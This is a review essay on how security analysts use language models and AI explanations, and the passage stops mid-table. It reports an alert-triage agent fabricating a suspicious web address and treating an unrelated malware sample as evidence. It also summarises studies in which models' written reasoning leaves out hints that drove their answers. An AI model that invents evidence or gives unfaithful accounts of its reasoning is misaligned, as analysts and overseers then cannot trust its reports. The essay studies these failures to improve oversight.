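Many analysts already use language models to make sense of technical evidence. *LLMs in the SOC* (2025) covers 3,090 queries from 45 analysts over ten months, according to *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026). Analysts averaged about seven queries a month each, so they used the model only occasionally. In 31% of these queries, they wanted help understanding commands, according to *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026). For instance, an analyst who finds an unfamiliar command in a log can ask what it does, then judge whether an administrator would have had reason to run it.

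Between January 2025 and April 2026, Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations who had experience with language models. The practitioners particularly valued help with summaries and reports. One engineer was testing automated report writing when interviewed and later said the SOC had put it into regular use. Another participant gave a model the manual for an unfamiliar Cisco device and asked it to interpret the device's log. These tasks use the model's ability to handle text and leave the security decision to a person.

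Most participants rejected language models for core decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms," said one, who wanted the same input to always produce the same result. One SOC manager's model kept flagging nightly backups as possible data theft, because they were large encrypted transfers and the model had no information about the backup schedule. As practitioners delegated more to models, they worried less about false alarms and more about missing attacks because they relied on the models too much.

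Participants disagreed about automatic responses. One analyst considered them too risky, while another thought waiting was worse, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated the triage of "impossible traveller" alerts, in which one account logs in from two distant places within too short a time. Analysts there had therefore handed over part of a decision much like the one about jsmith. Most participants, however, preferred assistance to automation in triage. These accounts come from interviews, and Thurner and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have exaggerated how carefully they check a model's output.

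In *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral students spent six months with the security staff of a multinational company and built language-model tools with them. The 18 participants included analysts, managers and members of related teams. Analysts wanted help writing searches for the SIEM, because the search language was complicated and the vendor's examples covered too few situations.

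The first version of the search tool disrupted analysts' work. It relied mainly on the vendor's examples and had no separate field for an alert's details, so it filled searches with generic or invented values. Analysts could type the details into their request but disliked doing so. The researchers added a box for log data and collected examples from the analysts' own investigations. Analysts then reported using the tool more often and finding it less disruptive. The SOC director had also told them to contribute examples, so pressure from management may explain part of the increase.

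Another tool drafted reports on the causes of serious incidents. The researchers told the model to cite evidence from the incident and to write "Not available in provided data" when a detail was missing. This gives analysts a way to tell findings from guesses, if the model follows the instructions. A third tool was meant to find machines that had stopped reporting to the security platform, draft emails to their owners, and send them once a person approved. The company's AI governance team had not approved automatic access to the necessary data, so analysts had to supply it by hand.

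### An agent that investigates alerts

Banstola and colleagues studied an agent that carries out most of a Tier 1 investigation. Two doctoral students worked as analysts in a university SOC for about 14 months and built the agent from what they learnt there. Starting from a ticket, the SOC's record of an alert, the agent looks up outside addresses in threat databases, searches the logs for the internal machine involved and tries to identify the machine's owner. It then drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. The agent can only read data, so it can't take actions such as locking an account, though a bad investigation may still mislead an analyst.

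Other analysts could use the agent during the last four months if their managers considered them experienced enough. Six analysts ran 108 tickets through it between 29 April and 31 July 2026, and three of them accounted for 100 of the tickets. Banstola and colleagues compared each draft with the report the analyst finally filed. Analysts used at least some of the agent's text in 91% of tickets, but their verdict matched the agent's in only 67%, and they kept its recommendation in 69%. Measuring only reused text would therefore have overstated how much they relied on the agent's judgement.

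The verdicts they changed follow a clear pattern:

| Agent's verdict | Tickets | Analyst filed benign | Analyst filed uncertain | Analyst filed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts made the verdict less alarming in 34 tickets and more alarming in only 2. Their local knowledge, which the agent lacked, accounts for many of these changes. Fifteen of the 26 uncertain cases that analysts closed as benign involved the same kind of network tunnel, which looks suspicious in isolation but is common where students run their own devices.

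Analysts accepted the agent's benign verdict all 38 times. They may have been right to, since most alerts are harmless and a cautious agent may call something benign only when the evidence is clear. But any attack the agent missed would be among these tickets, and nobody independently checked them. Analysts also chose which tickets to give the agent, so they may have kept the hardest ones for themselves.

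### Screenshots and what they prove

Analysts were reluctant to use the first version of the agent, even when its findings were correct. It reported its search results as text, and one analyst insisted on repeating every search by hand. Analysts normally attached screenshots to their own reports, so the researchers made the agent take a screenshot of the web page behind each search. The language model wrote the report but could not create these images, so analysts could see that the results were real without repeating the search.

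Use of the agent then rose sharply. Analysts had run only three tickets through it in the four weeks before the change, but they used it for 48% of the SOC's tickets in the last four weeks the researchers tracked. They kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of the tickets that had them. Analysts' growing experience with the agent and the researchers' revisions to its report layout may also have contributed to the increase.

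A screenshot shows that a result is genuine, but not that it is relevant to the alert. In one ticket, the alert included a link to a known malware sample as background. The agent treated the sample as if it had turned up on the university's machine, looked it up in a malware database and called the alert malicious. The lookup was genuine, but nothing connected the sample to that machine. The analyst closed the alert as benign, and Banstola and colleagues agree that the agent was clearly wrong.

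In another ticket, the agent invented a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The analyst discovered this by asking where the address had come from. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts remained vigilant, but they found no other fabrications, and a single case is weak evidence of how often analysts would catch one. Analysts sent a follow-up message in only 17 of the 108 tickets and asked for evidence in only 6. They could also inspect the agent's searches on screen, so they may have been checking its work without sending messages.

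The three main users said the agent saved them time, and Banstola and colleagues estimate the saving at 30–50% per ticket. One user closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes, compared with an estimated 15 minutes by hand. Another took 20.6 minutes, and had estimated that manual work took 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. These comparisons are rough because the measured times include interruptions and the manual estimates come from memory.

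Banstola and colleagues also conclude that analysts became more comfortable trusting the agent when they could shape its behaviour. When analysts rewrote the agent's standing instructions themselves, the median similarity between its draft and the final report was 98%, compared with 70% under the original instructions. But the instructions also controlled the report's layout, so analysts may have changed less because the draft already looked the way they wanted.

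By the last two weeks, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion," using the researchers' name for the agent. Management had not approved it, and analysts used it at their own risk, which may have made them more careful than they would be with an approved tool. Banstola and colleagues suggest having independent analysts reinvestigate some of the tickets. The 38 that everyone agreed were benign would be a good place to start, because no disagreement would have alerted the researchers to a missed attack there.

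## Why can an explanation leave trust miscalibrated?

Even when every statement in an explanation is true, an analyst may be unable to tell whether to believe the alert. Similarly, the malware lookup that misled Banstola and colleagues' agent was genuine but unrelated to the machine under investigation. An explanation may look as convincing for a false alarm as for a real attack, take as long to check as investigating the alert without it, or conflict with the criteria the analyst uses. It may also misdescribe what the model computed.

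### Good reasons for wrong alerts

Suppose a detector that looks for data theft raises two alerts on the same night, with these feature attributions:

| | Intruder copying files | Backup to a new provider |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Large outbound transfer | +0.40 | +0.42 |
| Destination never contacted before | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Activity at 2 a.m. | +0.15 | +0.13 |
| Score | 0.85 | 0.85 |

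Both attributions can have perfect fidelity, and both give an analyst good reason to worry. The important difference is the contract the company signed with the backup provider last week, which is not among the detector's inputs. If the first attribution raises an analyst's trust in the detector, the second will probably raise it just as much.

How far an explanation should change an analyst's mind depends on how much more often it accompanies real attacks than false alarms. By Bayes' rule,

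odds of an attack after reading = odds before × (share of attacks with a convincing explanation / share of false alarms with one)

Suppose one escalated alert in 100 is a real attack, and the explanation is convincing for 90% of attacks and 85% of false alarms. An alert with a convincing explanation then has about a 1.06% chance of being an attack, up from 1%. If the explanation were convincing for only 10% of false alarms, that chance would be about 8%. An analyst could easily feel equally persuaded in both cases.

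An experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) fits this account. The researchers told participants that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, then measured their accuracy after they saw its prediction and again after they saw an explanation. When the AI was wrong, participants' accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%. These estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit, but they give no evidence that explanations helped people most when the AI was wrong.

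Making explanations more persuasive doesn't fix miscalibrated trust. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The proportion was similar with neutral explanations and lower with explanations designed to persuade. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) also found that people trusted right and wrong explanations almost equally.

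Most of the practitioners Mink and colleagues studied wanted to see similar past cases, but these may encourage over-reliance. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a stock-trading experiment by Cau and colleagues. When the AI was confident but wrong, people over-relied on it more if it gave examples than if it gave features or rules.

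Some mistakes are unavoidable whatever the explanation. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two identical loan applications, one from a borrower who repays and one from a borrower who defaults. The AI gives the same advice on both, and nothing in the inputs could show which advice is wrong. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to judge reliance by whether people followed the AI when it was more likely to be right than they were. By that standard, an analyst who escalated both data-theft alerts may have relied on the detector appropriately, even though one was a false alarm.

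Explanations can help when they tell people something they don't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments and found that all three kinds of explanation reliably improved decisions about whether a text was deceptive. In the other experiment, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and the explanations added almost nothing to what they could work out for themselves. The deception result is good evidence against dismissing explanations altogether, but people are poor at spotting deception, so part of the gain may have come from following a more accurate AI more often. For the backup alert, the analyst would need the company's list of approved backup destinations, which a more detailed attribution could not supply.

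### Explanations that take too long to check

Fok and Weld argue mainly that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. Their example is an AI that judges whether a maze has a way through. Without an explanation, a person can either accept the AI's answer or solve the maze themselves. If the AI draws its path, the person can trace it to check whether it crosses a wall. The AI can then be useful even if it is less accurate than the person on average, because the person can quickly discard its bad paths and solve only those mazes unaided.

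They compare this to a class of mathematical problems, called NP-complete, whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One such problem is deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding such a colouring may take exponential time, so each added point can multiply the work. Checking a proposed colouring takes only one look at each connection.

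Some security explanations are quick to check, like the path through the maze. If a tool claims that a laptop contacted a known attack server and links to the log entry, an analyst can confirm the contact in seconds, although finding that entry among millions might have taken much longer. The analyst can't confirm the +0.35 for jsmith's new country this way, because they still have to check jsmith's travel plans.

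An explanation saves time only if it settles enough cases. Suppose an unaided investigation takes ten minutes, and reading and checking an explanation takes two. If the check settles 60% of alerts, the average time is

2 + 0.4 × 10 = 6 minutes

If it settles only 10%, the average is

2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 minutes

The explanation saves time only if it settles more than 20% of alerts. Below that, it only adds to what Singh and Mulgund call explanation load, and an analyst can reasonably ignore it.

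Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five tasks, and in all five the person and AI together outperformed either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the AI's answer and confidence score. The pattern is clear, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were published. A stronger test would be to classify new explanations before running the experiments.

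One conclusion can also be easier to verify than its opposite. If the AI's path through a maze crosses a wall, the path is wrong, but the maze may still have an exit. Similarly, confirmed contact with an attack server is good evidence for an alert, but finding no such contact is much weaker evidence that a machine is clean. An analyst can more easily verify a recommendation to close an alert if it names an innocent cause, such as a scheduled scan listed in the equipment database, than if it reports only that the AI found nothing suspicious.

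Rankings are even harder to verify. Fok and Weld consider a maze with three exits, where the AI names the nearest exit and draws the path to it. They expect this to help little, because the person needs to compare the shortest paths to all three exits. An explanation of why one alert belongs at the top of the queue has the same weakness if it gives reasons only for that alert.

Fok and Weld arguably set too high a standard. Many SOCs won't let a detector act alone, so an explanation that helps analysts do better than with a bare alert is valuable, even if the detector would have scored higher by itself. The deception experiment found this kind of improvement. Fok and Weld also accept that partial verification can be enough, as when an AI draws 90% of the path, and that faithful explanations may teach people an AI's strengths over time, so their argument is strongest for single decisions.

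### Reasons that clash with the analyst's own

Experts have their own idea of what makes an alert convincing, which is a likely reason trust fell in Roch and colleagues' 2026 experiment. A network analyst who suspects a port scan, for example, expects many short connections and few successful logins, the signs Bhusal and colleagues use to illustrate what a trustworthy explanation would contain. When they had security experts evaluate explanation methods, they concluded that the explanations needed to fit expert knowledge better.

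Suppose the attribution for a port scan instead gives most weight to the packets' time-to-live value, a counter that limits how far a packet can travel. Two different causes could produce this same attribution. The training attacks may all have come from laboratory machines with the same setting, in which case the detector has learnt to recognise those machines and will miss other attackers. Or scanning tools may build packets with unusual values, and the detector may have found a real signal that analysts don't use.

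Nadeem and colleagues show how a developer can use explanations to find and remove such spurious features from a network attack detector, but they also describe cases where explanations could mislead the developer. An analyst triaging an alert can't do this as easily, because testing whether a feature is spurious requires other data and probably a new version of the model. An analyst with more alerts waiting may be tempted to reject the alert instead.

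Rejecting an AI's advice whenever its explanation looks odd can lead to fewer correct decisions, even when odd explanations do signal a higher risk of error. Suppose an AI is right about 80 of 100 alerts, and its reasons look wrong to the analyst for 16 of those 80 and for 12 of the other 20. The advice is wrong in 12 of the 28 odd cases, or 43%, compared with 20% overall. But if the analyst rejects the advice in all 28 and follows the rest, they make 64 + 12 = 76 correct decisions, four fewer than by following everything. The odd cases deserve further investigation, because rejecting them all discards the 16 in which the AI was, in Fok and Weld's phrase, "right for the wrong reason".

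An explanation that matches the analyst's criteria can be just as misleading. The backup alert's attribution lists exactly what an analyst would look for in data theft, so it may strengthen a mistaken first impression.

Expertise can also make explanations more useful. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* describes an experiment by Wang and Yin on predicting whether offenders would reoffend. When people knew something about the subject, feature contributions could help them calibrate their trust. Fok and Weld list the same task among those where people with explanations failed to outperform both the AI alone and people alone. Explanations can therefore improve calibration without making a person and an AI together perform better than the better of the two alone. They may also help security experts calibrate their trust, if those experts know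 which of their own criteria are reliable.

### Explanations that misdescribe the model

LIME and SHAP fit a simple model to altered copies of a case. This model only approximates the detector, and the approximation can be poor if inputs interact or overlap. For example, a detector might raise a login's score from 0.10 to 0.40 if the country is foreign, the device's time zone is foreign, or both.

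Occlusion replaces one input at a time with an ordinary value and credits that input with the resulting fall in the score. If only the country is replaced, the score stays at 0.40 because the time zone is still foreign, so the country gets a credit of 0. The time zone gets 0 for the same reason. With Shapley values, each input adds 0.30 to the score if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, so each gets the average, 0.15.

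Both results are arithmetically correct. Occlusion measures what happens when one input changes and the rest stay the same, while Shapley values divide the whole increase in the score among the inputs. But an analyst who saw only the occlusion result might conclude that the login's location had played no part in the alert. Both calculations also use the detector's score for a login with a foreign country and a home time zone. If the training data contained almost no such logins, that score may be meaningless.

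These differences help explain why Bhusal and colleagues found so much disagreement between attribution methods. They tested the methods on system logs, malware and images altered to fool a classifier. Methods that trace the output back through the layers of a neural network identified the relevant inputs better than LIME and SHAP. Bhusal and colleagues also warn that a method can do well on numerical tests and still give high importance to irrelevant inputs. An analyst who sees only one attribution cannot tell that another method would have produced a different one.

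One remedy, which Nadeem and colleagues recommend considering, is a model simple enough to be its own explanation, such as a short decision tree. The analyst then sees the actual rule instead of an approximation. However, Fok and Weld cite studies in which such models led to no better decisions than complex models with approximate explanations. If a decision tree flagged the backup for its size, destination and timing, the analyst would see the exact rule, but the alert would still be wrong.

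Natural-language rationales have a different fidelity problem, because a language model can write a sensible reason that leaves out what influenced its answer. Suppose an alert is titled "Critical: stolen password", and the title leads the model to escalate it. The model's rationale might mention only the failed logins and the new country. If another tool had assigned the wrong title, the analyst could not tell from the rationale that the verdict depended on it.

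*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Turpin and colleagues gave earlier models questions containing hints, such as a suggestion that a wrong answer was right. The hints influenced the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their written reasoning.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, more often mention what influenced their answers. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described a hint's influence in 59% of the cases where the hint had affected its answer, compared with 7% for a similar non-reasoning model. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found reasoning models more faithful than others, though not completely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes in its review of earlier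 tests that faithfulness depends on the task as well as the model, so results on exam questions may not carry over to security logs.

The best evidence in favour of these rationales comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model would do in a similar case. A model judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The measure is

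normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictors' accuracy from 70% to 78%, the gain is 8 of a possible 30 percentage points, or about 27%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, this gain ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained information about how the models decide.

About 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Overall, 7.7% of GPT-5.2's explanations misled all five predictors. If a similar rate applied to alerts, an analyst who read 50 rationales a day would see about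 four misleading ones.

Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's explanations of its own answers were more informative than those written by another model, even a stronger one. When a SOC uses a language model to explain a separate detector's score, the explanation lacks this advantage unless the tool gives the language model information about the detector's calculation. However, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking a model to explain its own prediction can change the prediction, so an analyst may get a different verdict just by switching explanations on.

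Low fidelity doesn't always harm the analyst's decision. Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, whether an explanation helps the person check the answer matters more than its fidelity. A rationale could give a false account of how the model reached its verdict but quote a log entry that proves the attack. The analyst could use that entry to confirm the attack, even though the rationale would mislead a developer trying to fix the model.

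### Evidence from many studies

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust. They call this moderate in the abstract and weak in the main text. Weak is more accurate, since a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. Based on the variation they report between studies, the true correlation in most similar settings could be anywhere from roughly 0 to 0.4.

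The analysis also doesn't cover whether the AI systems deserved the trust. If explanations are equally convincing for right and wrong outputs, they could raise trust in both and produce this result.

Studies of performance are more informative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI performed 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. People gained more over working alone when the AI gave explanations, but Vaccaro and colleagues report no corresponding advantage over the better of the two. We would expect this pattern if explanations mainly persuaded people to follow an AI that was better than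 they were. But the comparison is exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in many ways. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated analysis.

The most hopeful result comes from *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025), which reanalysed 74 studies from an earlier review by Vaccaro's team. When people saw explanations but never learnt whether each decision was correct, the person and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people saw explanations and learnt the outcomes, the pair did 0.30 standard deviations better, although that estimate is uncertain enough that there may be no benefit.

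Feedback could plausibly overcome the problem of equally convincing explanations. An analyst who learns the outcomes may notice that large transfers at 2 a.m. from one particular server are always backups, and then interpret the same attribution differently. But only 10 of the 74 studies gave people feedback in any condition, and none randomly varied whether they received it. Berger and colleagues also note that learning suffers when feedback is late or unreliable, as it is in most SOCs.

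Explanations may also reduce independent judgement. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared explained AI advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI judged each case independently and human judgement settled disagreements. The independent procedure was more accurate in 11 of 16 sets of results, which covered 1,423 people. It did worse at detecting fake hotel reviews, where unaided people did little better than chance and so were poorly placed to settle disagreements.

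### The experiment on harmful consultations

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) examined how an explanation might lead people to abandon a correct judgement. They had 200 members of the public judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, first alone and then with an AI's advice. About half the participants also saw SHAP explanations. The researchers altered some of the data so that the AI was wrong half the time, and gave participants no feedback on their answers. They counted a "negative consultation" whenever someone gave up a correct first judgement to follow wrong advice.

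The explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and this perceived transparency was associated with harmful consultations in opposing ways. With trust and responsibility held constant, people who found the AI more transparent had fewer of them. But they also thought the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs went with more harmful consultations. In the researchers' statistical model, the associations add up to

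−0.255 + 0.211 (through trust) + 0.217 (through responsibility) = 0.173

The total association with helpful consultations, in which correct advice fixed a wrong first judgement, was almost the same at 0.174. So people who found the AI more transparent seem to have followed it more often whether it was right or wrong.

This doesn't show that the explanations themselves caused many mistakes. Seeing the explanations was only weakly correlated with harmful consultations (0.105), which could easily be due to chance in a sample of 200. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned the explanations, but not people's perceptions of transparency, trust or responsibility. They measured those perceptions after the task, so people who had followed the AI more often may have rated it more favourably to justify doing so.

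### How far lay results apply to experts

Expertise doesn't give a detector missing information, such as a backup contract, or make an unfaithful attribution faithful, so experiments with lay people are a reasonable guide to those problems. They are a poorer guide to verification, because an analyst can search the logs or call jsmith, whereas a car buyer on a website may have nothing to check a SHAP chart against. They could also miss much of the effect of a clash between an explanation's criteria and the user's own, since people without a settled way of judging a case have less for an explanation to contradict.

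The size of an effect is even less likely to carry over. Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowd workers benefited less from AI than other participants, so studies that recruit them may understate what professionals could gain. Matschak and colleagues' participants had little to lose from a mistake, and the AI they worked with was wrong half the time. Lay people could become less careful if they hold the AI responsible, while analysts who expect to answer for a decision, as some of Singh and Mulgund's interviewees did, may reject even good advice.

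## Which interface changes improve reliance?

Several proposed interface changes could help people tell right AI advice from wrong. Most give the analyst something besides the detector's reasons, such as the detector's track record or the log entry behind a claim. Researchers have measured some of the effects, but mostly on members of the public. The table shows how each change might look for the jsmith login.

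| Change | What the analyst sees | Intended effect on reliance | Has anyone measured it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence | "About 65 in 100 past logins with this score were attacks" | Follow confident advice more often than unconfident advice | Yes, with online workers |
| Decision-cost signal | "65% chance of an attack; investigate anything above 9%" | Stop closing alerts that are probably harmless but costly to miss | Only in simulation |
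| Disclosed limitations | "This detector often misjudges travelling staff" | Doubt the alerts it handles badly | Trust ratings only, with the public |
| Judgement first | "Escalate or close?", then the AI's advice | Notice disagreements with the AI | Yes, mostly with the public |
| Staged evidence | A few reasons at a time | Weigh each reason before accepting the advice | Yes, with the public, but inconclusively |
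| Linked sources | The log entry behind each claim | Reject claims the log contradicts | Yes, with the public |
| Attack-path map | A diagram from the outside address to the internal machine | Judge whether the events form one attack | Not yet |

### Calibrated confidence

A detector's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often its alerts are real, so that about 80% of alerts scored 0.8 are real attacks. Raw scores are often miscalibrated, but a tool can correct them using past outcomes. If only 30% of past logins scored 0.65 were attacks, the tool would display 30% for new logins with that score. Calibrated scores aren't always useful, though. If one alert in 100 is real, a detector that scores every alert 0.01 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help analysts decide which alerts to investigate first.

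In 2020, Zhang and colleagues had 72 online workers predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered alone, then chose between their own answer and the AI's. Half also saw the AI's confidence, expressed as how often it was right about similar people. They switched to the AI's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see the figure switched about equally often at every confidence level. Nine other workers saw a chart of Shapley contributions instead, which had no detectable effect on when they switched. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

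Neither display made the final answers more accurate. Participants alone were right 65% of the time, and the AI was right 75% of the time. A low confidence score was a good reason to doubt the AI, but participants had no better answer to replace its answer with, because the AI was more accurate than they were at every confidence level.

Confidence scores might help analysts, because analysts can investigate the alerts where the AI is uncertain. Suppose an AI is right on 57 of 60 alerts where it is confident and on 24 of 40 where it isn't. An analyst who follows the AI on every alert makes 81 correct decisions. One who investigates the 40 uncertain alerts and gets 30 right makes 87. But if the analyst gets only 22 of those right, the total is 79, and using the confidence score has led to worse decisions than following the AI every time.

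Calibration also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose engineers calibrate a detector on test data in which half the records are attacks. A score of 0.8 then means odds of 4 to 1. In a SOC where one alert in 1,000 is an attack, but the alerts otherwise look the same, the odds are

4 × 1/999 ≈ 0.004

or about a 0.4% chance of an attack. An analyst who took the 80% at face value would be badly misled.

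### Adding the cost of mistakes

In 2026, Chowdhury and Tanvir proposed an interface that shows a calibrated probability, an uncertainty label and a recommendation based on the cost threshold of about 0.09. They tested it by applying fixed rules to a public dataset of labelled network traffic, with no analysts involved. One rule represented an ordinary interface and escalated alerts scored 0.5 or more. Another represented an analyst misled by raw confidence scores and used a threshold of 0.7. They ran each rule on two detectors, a logistic regression and a random forest.

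| Escalation rule | Missed attacks, logistic regression | False alarms, logistic regression | Missed attacks, random forest | False alarms, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 23,693 | 12,959 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| 0.7 or more | 32,490 | 9,285 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Proposed, about 0.09 | 2,286 | 20,396 | 77 | 18,007 |

If a missed attack counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the proposed rule cuts the weighted error total by 83% for one detector and 93% for the other, compared with the 0.5 rule. But this reduction comes from a lower threshold, so it doesn't show that a better screen helps. A real analyst with a full queue may not follow a recommendation to investigate an alert that has a 10% chance of being an attack. The supposedly misleading rule also had a slightly lower weighted error total than the ordinary one for the random forest, which weakens the claim that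 it represents a harmful display.

The uncertainty label marks probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55 as highly uncertain, which makes sense only for an analyst who acts at 0.5. The recommended threshold is 0.09, so an alert at 0.10 would be labeled as low uncertainty even though it is barely above the threshold. A safety rule escalates every highly uncertain alert, but it has no effect because those alerts are already far above the threshold.

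Chowdhury and Tanvir have planned a 40-person study that would measure decisions, time and cost-weighted errors. Their proposed display adds the calibrated score, the label and the recommendation all at once, so the study couldn't show which of them helped. Also testing a version of the display that adds only the calibrated score would make the results much more useful.

### Telling people where the AI fails

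Ventura and colleagues preregistered their skin-lesion study, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. They randomly gave each of their 418 participants one of five introductions to the AI. One had no example predictions, another had two confident predictions, a third had two unconfident ones, and a fourth had one of each. The fifth also had one of each, and showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction.

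People who were warned of these limitations rated their trust in the predictions at about 73 out of 100, compared with about 71 for people who saw the same mix of examples without the warning. That difference could easily be due to chance. People who saw no examples averaged about 67, but comparing them with the warned group doesn't isolate the effect of the warning, because the two groups also differed in whether they had seen examples.

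The effect on calibration was also inconsistent. Ventura and colleagues measured the gap between people's trust ratings and the AI's performance, using six measures of performance. The gap differed significantly between the limitations group and the group without examples on only three measures. The 15 cases that people saw explained about 31% of the variation in calibration, and the introductions explained about an additional 3%.

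Part of that 31% comes from arithmetic alone. If everyone rates their trust at 70, people for whom the AI got 60% of cases right are 10 points too trusting, and people for whom it got 80% right are 10 points too sceptical, even if nobody noticed how well the AI was doing. The cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the raw trust ratings.

Disclosure takes little time because people read it once instead of with every alert. Participants took about 34 minutes on average to complete the whole study, with only small and inconsistent differences in time between introductions. But participants rated predictions without acting on them, and most had no way of checking a diagnosis. An analyst could do more with a specific limitation. For example, a note that the detector misjudges travelling staff is a reason to check jsmith's calendar, whereas a general warning that AI makes mistakes applies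 equally to every alert.

### Asking for a judgement before showing advice

Asking for the analyst's judgement first is one kind of cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before accepting advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs on 199 online workers. Participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a pictured meal and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its advice and explanation immediately, while others had to decide first, click to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it.

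When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately followed its choice of ingredient 64% of the time and identified the right one 8% of the time. With the forcing designs, people followed the AI's choice 48% of the time and identified the right ingredient 27% of the time. People without any AI identified the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same meals, so the forcing designs recovered only part of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

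Over all the meals, accuracy in identifying the ingredient was almost the same, at 56% with immediate advice and 57% with forcing. Since a quarter of the advice was wrong, we can estimate how people did when it was correct:

immediate advice: (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75 ≈ 72%

forcing designs: (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75 ≈ 67%

People therefore seem to have lost some of the benefit of correct advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) likewise describes the results as a fall in reliance on both wrong and correct predictions. Lower reliance on both may still be worthwhile in a SOC if following wrong advice lets attacks through and rejecting correct advice only wastes a few minutes.

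The three forcing designs didn't differ detectably, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer asking for an initial judgement over imposing a delay. People did best on wrong advice with the designs they liked and trusted least, which is a good reason not to choose between displays by satisfaction survey. The improvement was larger among people who enjoy demanding mental work.

The results for more specialised decisions are mixed. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays with an AI's help. Those who gave a provisional decision before seeing the AI's findings took no longer, but they rated its advice as less useful. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions, with 373 participants, in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations.

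A 30-second wait would take a quarter of a two-minute triage. Asking analysts for an initial judgement may add less time, since they have to form a view anyway, but *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and hurt performance. Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only in cases where it is likely to improve the decision. Asking analysts for their own judgement first on one alert in ten would add very little work and give the SOC the data it needs to measure RAIR and RSR.

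### Revealing evidence in stages

CORTEX and Rajhans's hybrid display both hide some detail until the analyst asks for it, but neither study compared this with showing the same detail all at once. *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation* (Yao, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, came closer to that comparison. Seventy volunteers, recruited through personal networks, student communities and online forums, judged whether 25 short news items were true or fake, both before and after seeing the AI's advice. The advice was wrong on 10 items.

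One display used SHAP to highlight the words that influenced the AI. Another revealed the 24 most influential words three at a time, and a third added a warning that the AI might fail on satire, ambiguous framing or unfamiliar events.

| | Advice only | All highlights | Staged | Staged with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
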